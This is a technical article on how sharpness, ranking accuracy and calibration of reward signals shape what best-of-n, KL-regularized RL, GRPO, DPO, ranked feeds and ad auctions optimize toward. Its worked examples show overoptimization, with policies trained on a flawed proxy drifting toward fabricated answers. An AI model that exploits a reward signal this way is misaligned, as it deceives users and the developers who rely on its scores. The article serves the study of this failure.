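# Sharp versus accurate reward signals, and what optimizers do with each

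## What sharp, accurate and calibrated mean for a reward signal

A reward signal is a number that scores an output. The optimizer is the procedure that searches for outputs with higher scores, and the policy is the system whose outputs it changes. The outputs may be a chatbot's answers, the posts in a feed or the advertisements beside a search result. The score may come from a trained model, a fixed rule, a language model that grades answers (a judge) or a prediction of who will click. It is nearly always a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality people want but can rarely measure on every output.

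A reward signal can be good in three ways. A sharp signal gives widely separated scores to the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. A signal with high ranking accuracy puts those outputs in the right order, however small the gaps between their scores. With a calibrated signal, answers that score 0.7 are worth 0.7 on average, and the same holds for every other score. Imperfect signals often have one of these properties and lack another, though the three are easy to conflate because a perfect signal has them all.

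### From comparisons to a trained policy

Language models usually get a learned reward signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people wrote. They then show annotators a prompt with two answers and record which one each annotator prefers, because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. From these comparisons a second network, the reward model, learns to give a score $r(x,y)$ to any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

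$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, it wins 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ is the loser.

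In the last step the developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, uses the penalty to limit overoptimization, where the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

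Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, with algorithms such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO, is the usual optimizer for that objective. It samples outputs and shifts the policy's probability toward those that score higher. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. A ranked feed sorts candidate items by a predicted response, such as a click, and shows the top of the list. An advertising auction combines predicted clicks with advertisers' bids to pick a winner and set a price. Optimization strength is how far any of these methods moves the outputs from where they began, measured by KL divergence or, for best-of-n, by n.

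### The three properties in numbers

Write $r^*$ for the true reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define ranking accuracy as the share of output pairs for which the proxy and the true reward agree on the order:

$$\Pr\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

When the proxy gives two outputs the same score, that counts as an error unless they are equally good. InstructGPT's reward models agreed with the labelers whose data they were trained on for 72.4% of pairs, and with a separate group of labelers for 69.6%. The training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so an accuracy near 70% leaves less room for improvement than it seems to.

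The measure of sharpness is reward variance, the variance of the score over outputs that the policy itself produces for one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such outputs:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The policy appears in this formula, so one reward model can be sharp for one policy and flat for another. The true reward does not appear in it at all. (Reinforcement learning has another well-known variance, the sampling noise in gradient estimates, which is a separate matter.)

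A signal is calibrated, over a stated distribution of outputs, if for every score $s$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y)\mid r(x,y)=s\big]=s$$

In this example, the policy produces three answers to one prompt equally often, and every score is on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below shows the average distance between a score and the mean true reward of the answers that received it.

| Signal | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Reward variance | Pairs in the right order | Calibration gap |
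|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Sharp only | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0 of 3 | 0.53 |
| Accurate ranking only | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.00007 | 3 of 3 | 0.41 |
| Calibrated only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The sharp signal's scores have almost three times the variance of the true values and rank every pair of answers in the wrong order. The accurate signal is like a lenient examiner who gives every student about 90% but still ranks them correctly. The calibrated signal gives every answer the same score, which is the average of the true values.

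A calibrated signal can never be sharper than the true reward, because each of its scores is an average of true rewards, and averages vary less than the values that go into them. Sharpness also depends on units. Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so Razin and colleagues normalize reward models before comparing them. Stretching the lenient examiner's marks would make them sharp again. Rescaling doesn't help when most of a signal's range covers outputs that the policy almost never produces.

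### An older distinction

Medicine has long distinguished two of these properties, which it calls discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the c-statistic, which takes every pair of patients in which only one had the event and counts how often the model gave that patient the higher risk (*Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*). The c-statistic is therefore closely related to ranking accuracy. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives an example of a model that discriminates well but is poorly calibrated. It predicts risks of 7% and 1% for two kinds of patient whose observed risks are 70% and 10%, so a doctor who relied on its predictions would badly undertreat both.

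Language-model judges show the same split on a smaller scale. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two of them on 56 graded outcomes from WebShop, a simulated online store where software agents shop. RubricForge, the paper's own method, ranked the outcomes a little better than the older G-Eval (its rank correlation with the true grades was 0.410, against 0.370), but its scores were further from those grades on average (0.336 away, against 0.288). RubricForge tended to give decisive scores such as 0.2 and 1.0, which improved its ranking but increased its average error.

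Weather forecasters worked out the arithmetic. They grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster uses only a few different probabilities $p_k$, each on a share $w_k$ of days, and that it rains on a fraction $q_k$ of those days and on a fraction $\bar y$ of all days. The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) begins with the average squared error on the days with forecast $p_k$:

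$$q_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-q_k)p_k^2=(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$$

Averaging over all the days and splitting the last term around $\bar y$ gives

$$\text{Brier}=C-R+U,\qquad C=\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2,\qquad R=\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2,\qquad U=\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

Here $C$ is the calibration error, $R$ the resolution and $U$ the uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, so no forecaster can change it. Resolution is the part of the score that rewards separating wet days from dry ones.

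In a town where it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning has no calibration error and no resolution. The Brier score is 0.21, equal to the uncertainty, and the forecasts are useless for deciding which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 15% on 80 of the days and 90% on the other 20, and it rains at those rates. Resolution is then 0.09 and the Brier score falls to 0.12. A third sorts the days the same way but says 50% instead of 15% and 60% instead of 90%. Resolution is still 0.09, but the calibration error is 0.116, so the score is 0.236, worse than always forecasting the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general test: a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error.

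A fourth forecaster gets it backwards, giving a 90% chance of rain on the dry days and 15% on the wet ones. Resolution is again 0.09, because it equals the variance of the forecasts after recalibration, which would reverse them. High resolution therefore means that the forecasts contain information that someone who has the outcomes could recover by recalibrating them. An optimizer that climbs the raw score doesn't get that correction.

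Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Their simulation draws a state of the atmosphere each day, and the outcome scatters around it with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows the state and issues the outcome's distribution given that state. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and always issues the long-run distribution, with variance 2. Both passed the standard calibration check over 10,000 rounds, but the ideal forecaster's forecasts are more concentrated, which Gneiting and colleagues call sharper. For a yes-or-no event, a concentrated forecast lies near 0 or 1, so sharp, calibrated forecasts also differ widely from day to day. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, just as reward variance takes no account of the true reward, so the calibration condition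 is essential to keep forecasters from increasing sharpness by exaggerating.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers usually compress calibration into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $n$ predictions into bins by predicted probability, compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and averages the differences:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|I_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}(I_b)-\text{conf}(I_b)\big|$$

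Here $I_b$ is the set of predictions in bin $b$, $\text{freq}$ is the observed frequency and $\text{conf}$ is the average prediction. The ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins, and errors inside a bin can cancel. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of weather, where the real frequencies are 20% and 40%. When both kinds are pooled in one bin, the frequencies average 30% and the measured error is zero. A forecaster who always states the base rate also has an ECE of zero.

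*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows that looking at calibration error alone can hide a large loss of accuracy. Resin tested a recalibration method that an earlier study had ranked best by calibration error. The method replaces each predicted class probability with the observed frequency in its bin, class by class, without making the results sum to one. On seven image classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, calibration error fell from 0.039 to 0.003 (in hundredths of a Brier point), but the share of pictures labeled correctly also fell, from 77.5% to 48.3%. Under a stricter definition, which covers all 100 probabilities together, part of this damage counts as miscalibration, so it matters a lot which calibration error a paper reports.

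The natural way to check a reward model's calibration is to test whether, in pairs of answers with a score gap of $\Delta$, the higher-scoring answer is preferred at a rate of $\sigma(\Delta)$. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, found a very good fit for models trained on helpfulness data and slight under-confidence for models trained on a mixture of helpful and harmless data. The paper limits this result to answers like those in the training set, and reports that calibration worsened at higher scores, toward which optimization pushes answers. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error under 3% after fitting two parameters on half of the test data. That error is for the adjusted probabilities, but an optimizer would normally use the raw score.

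Better-calibrated reward models tend to be more accurate. Thies and colleagues took reward models from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, converted their scores for four candidate answers into probabilities that each was the best, and measured the calibration error of those probabilities. Lower error correlated strongly but imperfectly with higher benchmark accuracy. However, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), training only on which answer won, rather than on how much annotators agreed, moderately improved accuracy but tended to worsen calibration.

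### Three meanings of "accurate"

The literature uses "accuracy" for at least three things. Most reward-model papers mean ranking accuracy. Others mean calibration. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, which gives medical guidance, describes calibration as the accuracy of the estimated risks. The Anthropic paper uses both senses within two pages. A third meaning is that the reward model tracks what people really want. A model can rank accurately and be well calibrated but still fail to do this if the annotators themselves prefer the wrong thing.

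The terminology around "sharpness" is also inconsistent. In the 1960s, the word referred to a component of the Brier score that forecasters wanted to minimize. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces how the same quantity was later called "refinement loss" and, by some writers, "resolution".

From here on, ranking accuracy means that scores put outputs in the right order, calibration means that scores match average true values, and sharpness means reward variance. Where the target is in doubt, we specify which one we mean.

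### What pairwise training leaves open

Bradley-Terry training determines gaps between answers to the same prompt and nothing else. Take any reward model and add a constant $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, say 5 points for every answer to a mathematics question and minus 5 for every poem. In each comparison the constant cancels:

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

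Adding a constant to the reward for every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, the ranking accuracy, the reward variance for each prompt or the best-of-n choice. Rafailov and colleagues add that it doesn't change the best policy under the KL-penalized objective either, because it shifts every policy's score on that prompt equally. The InstructGPT developers shifted their reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average, but that fixes one constant for the whole model, and the constant for each prompt can still vary.

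A score of 2 on a poem and a score of 2 on a proof therefore need not mean the same thing, and a model can be well calibrated on pairs even if its absolute scores mean nothing. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further and questions whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ranking when the only data are comparisons. That seems too strong if one accepts the Bradley-Terry formula, since the frequency of each preference then determines the gap between the two responses' rewards. But the doubt is justified for absolute scores, which can be calibrated only with ratings or outcomes from outside the comparisons.

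In practice, the free constants that pairwise training leaves undetermined hold some useful information about which prompts have good answers, probably because one network scores all prompts with the same weights. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to pick the best 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts, which requires comparing scores across prompts. They then subtracted from each score the model's average for that prompt, estimated on separate answers. This kept the order within each prompt the same, but the human helpfulness ratings of the selected answers fell for all six models. On a scale from 0 to 4, they fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on pairwise preferences and by 0.07 to 0.15 for the three trained on ratings. However, the scores did not form a dependable scale across datasets. For five of the six models,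 a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the data kept 46 to 60% in a related dataset. The two datasets differ in their answers and raters, so part of that increase may reflect a real difference in answer quality.

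## What each optimizer takes from the numbers

Two optimizers can train on the same scores and produce different policies, because some respond only to the order of the scores, others to the gaps between them, and a few to the level of each score. In the example below, a chatbot has four possible answers to a medical question. The table gives each answer's probability under the starting policy, its true value, and its score under three imperfect signals.

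| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Sharp signal | Flat signal | Calibrated signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 0.01 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.909 |
| Vague | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Partial | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Full | 0.10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.909 |

The average true value at the start is 0.398. The sharp signal scores the fabricated answer highest but ranks the other three correctly. Because fabricated answers are rare, it still correctly ranks 96.6% of pairs of different answers from the starting policy. The flat signal is the true value divided by 20, so it ranks every answer correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.00015, against 0.061 for the true value. The calibrated signal can't distinguish a fabricated answer from a full one, so it gives both their average true value, weighted by how often the policy produces each, which is 0.10/0.11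 = 0.909.

The next table shows the average true value after optimization. Smaller values of β mean a weaker KL penalty and so stronger optimization.

| Signal | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | Best-of-10 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.557 | 0.833 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| Sharp | 0.533 | 0.677 | 0.572 | 0.155 | 0.748 | 0.366 |
| Flat | 0.404 | 0.414 | 0.431 | 0.468 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
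| Calibrated | 0.523 | 0.732 | 0.883 | 0.909 | 0.781 | 0.909 |

### Best-of-n and ranked lists

Best-of-n uses only the order. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that one draw from the starting policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner of $n$ draws is $y$ if all of them score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, therefore write the resulting policy, when no two answers have equal scores, as

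$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

This formula depends only on how the scores compare with each other, so stretching or squashing them makes no difference. The flat signal therefore does exactly as well as the true value in the last two columns.

With the sharp signal, best-of-n picks the fabricated answer whenever it is among the draws. The chance of that is $1-0.99^n$, which is 9.6% for 10 draws and 63.4% for 100. The average true value rises to about 0.774 near $n=17$ and then falls. Best-of-n limits this damage because it can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was at the start.

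Papers often plot best-of-n results against KL divergence using the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is an upper bound. For the sharp signal, the true divergence is 1.19 at $n=10$ and 3.11 at $n=100$, while the formula gives 1.40 and 3.62. The gap can grow without limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$ however large $n$ is, but the formula keeps growing. Plots that use the formula can therefore make best-of-n appear to have moved further from the starting model than it has.

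A ranked feed that shows the top $k$ items also uses only the order, but it has no starting policy to keep rare items rare. Suppose the four answers are posts, each in the pool once, and the feed shows two. With the flat signal, the feed shows the full and partial posts, which are worth 0.75 on average. With the sharp signal, it immediately shows the fabricated and full posts, which are worth 0.5 on average.

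### KL-regularized training

Training with a KL penalty uses the gaps between scores, and uses them exponentially. For one prompt, the policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is an exponential tilt of the starting policy. To see why it is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

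$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi_\beta$. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results.

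The tilt changes the odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on their gap:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_\beta(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\,e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}$$

A reward lead of β multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7, and a lead of 5β multiplies them by 148. Under the sharp signal, the fabricated answer's reward is 0.2 higher than the full answer's, but it starts out one-tenth as likely. It becomes the more likely of the two when $e^{0.2/\beta}$ exceeds 10, that is, when β is below 0.087.

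The sharp signal's row in the table shows a small example of overoptimization. The average true value peaks at about 0.686 near β = 0.17 and falls to 0.155 at β = 0.05, where 85% of answers are fabricated, while the average proxy reward climbs from 0.25 at the start to 0.42, 0.68, 0.86 and 0.97 across the four values of β.

Calculus shows when the fall begins. Let $\lambda=1/\beta$ measure the optimization pressure. Differentiating the tilt gives

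$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]=\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(r),\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r^*]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(r,r^*)$$

The proxy reward never falls as pressure increases, because a variance is never negative. The true reward falls as soon as its covariance with the signal under the current policy turns negative. For the sharp signal, this covariance is clearly positive at the start, when most comparisons involve vague and partial answers. By β = 0.05 the policy is choosing almost entirely between fabricated and full answers, which is the one comparison the signal gets wrong. This problem can't be predicted from the signal's 96.6% accuracy on the starting policy.

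The flat signal has the opposite problem. Its largest gap is 0.05, so even at β = 0.05 the odds of a full answer against a fabricated one grow only 2.7 times. Its scores are the true values divided by 20, so dividing β by 20 would cancel the difference exactly, and at β = 0.01 the flat signal would reach the 0.833 that the true value reaches at β = 0.2. Whether a signal is too flat therefore depends on β. But β is usually one setting for all prompts, so lowering it for prompts with tiny gaps also weakens the restraint on prompts with large ones. The tilt also describes only the end of training, and Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradients progress slowly when the starting variance is low.

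Using the gaps between scores helps when those gaps are accurate. With the true value as the signal, the tilt at β = 0.2 reaches 0.833 at a KL divergence of 1.12, slightly better than best-of-10, which reaches 0.825 at 1.17. With the sharp signal, best-of-10 reaches 0.748 at a divergence of 1.19, while the tilt at β = 0.18 reaches 0.684 at 1.23. The tilt does worse here because it gives heavy weight to the fabricated answer's lead of 0.2, whereas best-of-n uses only the ranking.

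Several papers connect the two methods. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that as β approaches zero, the tilted policy's choice between two outputs depends only on which has the higher score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that draws $n$ outputs and picks one at random, with odds that rise exponentially with its score. Changing the temperature can move this method toward ordinary best-of-n, and increasing $n$ brings it closer to the tilt. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with its rank among the starting policy's outputs before training, which would fully fix the flat signal but leave the sharp signal's error in place. The paper calls this step "calibration", although it is unrelated to whether scores match true values.

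### Policy gradients, one step at a time

Policy-gradient training moves toward the tilt in many small steps. Each step uses the formula

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

where the baseline $b$ can be any number that doesn't depend on the output. Most algorithms use an average reward, so an output becomes more likely if it beats the average. RLOO uses the mean of the other samples in the group. As Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, this equals subtracting the mean of the whole group, up to a constant that the learning rate absorbs.

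Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter (a logit) for each answer. The gradient for an answer is then its probability times its lead over the mean, $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$. The sharp signal has a mean of 0.25, and its first step is as follows:

| Answer | Probability | Score minus mean | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 0.01 | +0.75 | +0.0075 |
| Vague | 0.49 | −0.25 | −0.1225 |
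| Partial | 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.0600 |
| Full | 0.10 | +0.55 | +0.0550 |

The fabricated answer has the highest score but gets the smallest upward push, because the policy rarely produces it. Early training looks healthy because nearly all of the movement is away from vague answers. In practice, the optimizer works from samples, and 92% of groups of eight answers contain no fabricated one. As the fabricated answer becomes more probable, its push grows, and so does the danger. With the flat signal, each answer's push is one-twentieth of what it would be with the true value.

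The example leaves out the effect of shared parameters. Real language models use the same parameters for all outputs, so an update that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) adds another operation. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and converts each reward into an advantage:

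$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant, leaves the advantages unchanged.

Dividing by $\sigma$ corrects for the flat signal's compressed scale. Suppose a group of eight contains four vague answers, three partial ones and one full one. The flat signal gives them advantages of −0.81, 0.33 and 2.24, the same as the true value would. In the tilt, the division replaces β with roughly $\sigma\beta$ for each prompt, so the optimizer pushes harder where the scores are closer together.

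Enlarging small differences is useful only if they are real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) models each score as a true utility $f$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$, so $\sigma^2\approx\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2$. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is added to the four-answer example, signal makes up 99% of the variance when the scores are the true values, but only 28% with the flat signal. The division still enlarges both sets of scores to the same overall size. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a corresponding lower bound on the error of each prompt's gradient estimate under this normalization. When rewards are noisy, the bound is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

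Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on scores from a learned reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the model's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

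Recommendations provide an extreme case of the problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to answer Reddit users who ask for films, books or music. A natural reward for a title is the share of respondents who named it. Suppose 40 people replied, the model generates eight lists, and at a given position only one list has a title that anyone named. The reward for that title is 1/40 if one person named it and 1 if all 40 did. After the division, the successful list has an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others −0.35 in both cases, so a title named by one person counts as much as a title named by everyone.

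In one run with Llama-3.2-3B, training on these averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps, and KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. But another model trained normally on the same reward once the developers controlled the length of its lists, so the divergence looks like a worst case. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids the problem, because prompts with small differences then keep their small weight. Li, Jiang and colleagues settled on a reward of 1 for a title that at least one person named and 0 otherwise. With rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of eight, $\sigma$ varies by a factor of at most 1.51 among groups whose scores are not all equal, so dividing by it can't magnify anything much.

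When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning, however the scores are rescaled. If a checker marks answers right or wrong and the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers all get the same score is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no gradient. With groups of 64, the figure would still be 17%. In 64 attempts at each problem, the model had either always failed or always succeeded on 11.2% of them, and for those the formula predicts that no group size would help. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with equal scores and samples replacements.

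Scoring differently can also reduce ties. The earlier method for training on Reddit requests compared each list with the titles from one randomly chosen reply, and all eight lists had the same score in 55% of comparisons. Counting the titles from every reply cut this to 12%. With this change and equally frequent sampling of every request, training took 25 to 53% as many steps to match the score the old method reached after 2,000 steps.

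For groups that do disagree, Bay and Yearick work out exactly what the division changes. Suppose $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, so that $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the correct answers and $\bar s_-$ the average over the incorrect ones. The update is

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)\ \text{ with the division},\qquad \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)\ \text{ without it}$$

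Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. In a simulation with 6,000 one-parameter "prompts", GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, reached 0.88 in the same number of steps. The checker in that simulation never made mistakes. With a noisy reward model, part of the extra weight would go to errors, so whether to divide by $\sigma$ depends mainly on how reliable small score differences are.

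### Preference pairs and auctions

DPO trains on comparisons and uses no scores. It treats $\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, a rearrangement of the tilt formula, as the policy's implied reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight proportional to $\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At the start every implied reward is zero, so every pair has the same weight of one half. The weight then shrinks for pairs the policy already orders correctly.

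If developers use a reward model to label the pairs, DPO uses only which answer scored higher, not by how much. It can recover the size of the gap only from how often one answer beats the other in repeated comparisons.

Advertising auctions depend on the level of the predictions. In a common design, each advertiser bids an amount per click, the auction ranks advertisements by bid times predicted click rate, and the winner pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose two advertisements have click rates of 0.2 and 0.5 (far higher than real ones) and bids of \$4 and \$1. Their ranking scores are 0.80 and 0.50, so the first wins and pays 0.50/0.2 = \$2.50 per click.

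Adding 0.1 to both predictions would change nothing in best-of-n, the tilt or GRPO, but here it lowers the price to 0.60/0.3 = \$2.00. Dividing both predictions by 20 changes neither the winner nor the price, because the factor cancels. It no longer cancels when a competitor offers a fixed sum for being shown. An offer of \$0.30 per view should lose to an advertisement worth \$0.80 per view, but it would win after the division, because the auction would value that advertisement at \$0.04. Auctions also favor predictions that happen to be too high, because they choose among many noisy ones.

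### When calibration prevents overoptimization

The calibrated signal's row in the table has a special property. Its average true value never falls as optimization gets stronger, and at every point it equals the average score. This follows from a short identity. Suppose that the signal is calibrated on the starting policy, and that the new policy reweights outputs only according to their score, so that $\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(r(y))$ for some function $w$. Then

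$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[w(r)\,r^*\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[w(r)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^*\mid r]\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[w(r)\,r\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$$

The second step groups outputs by score. Every output in a group has the same weight, so only the group's average true value matters, and by calibration that average equals the score. The new policy's expected true reward therefore equals its expected proxy reward.

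The tilt satisfies the condition on reweighting, with $w=e^{r/\beta}/Z$. So does best-of-n if it breaks ties at random. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives its weight as $n$ times the $(n-1)$th power of the share of outputs that score no higher, so the weight depends only on the score. In a related result for reinforcement learning, *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that a calibrated model of an environment's dynamics gives the correct value for a policy.

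The tilt never lowers the expected score, so it can't overoptimize a signal that meets both conditions. But this doesn't guarantee improvement, since optimizing a calibrated signal that gives every output the same score changes nothing. In the example, optimizing the calibrated signal gets no further than 0.909, because the signal can't distinguish the full answer from the fabricated one.

A reward signal doesn't have to be calibrated to avoid overoptimization. Let $h(s)$ be the average true value of outputs with score $s$ under the starting policy. The same steps give $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[h(r)]$, so if $h$ never decreases, putting more weight on high scores can't reduce the true reward. The flat signal is badly calibrated, but its $h(s)=20s$ always increases, so it is safe at any optimization strength. The sharp signal fails this condition because its $h$ rises from 0.2 to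 0.5 to 1 and then drops to 0 at the top score. Full calibration also requires $h(s)=s$, which makes it possible to know how good the optimized policy is from its average score, without measuring the true reward.

Calibration requires that outputs with the same score have true values that average to that score. Being unbiased isn't enough. If a judge's scores equal the true value plus random error, they are right on average for each output, but the highest scores tend to be too high because they are more likely to include positive errors.

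### Where the identity fails

Calibration measurements average over typical outputs, but optimization moves toward the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose the sharp signal instead gave the vague and partial answers their true values, 0.2 and 0.5, and scored the full answer 0.95 and the fabricated answer 1.0. The average gap between score and true value on the starting policy would be only 0.015, which would pass for excellent calibration. But the order of the answers would be unchanged, so best-of-100 would still yield a true value of 0.366, even though its picks would have an average score of 0.98.

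*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the tilt formula. Each output's weight grows exponentially with its score, so errors among the highest scores dominate as the KL divergence grows. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the very highest scores may be mostly errors.

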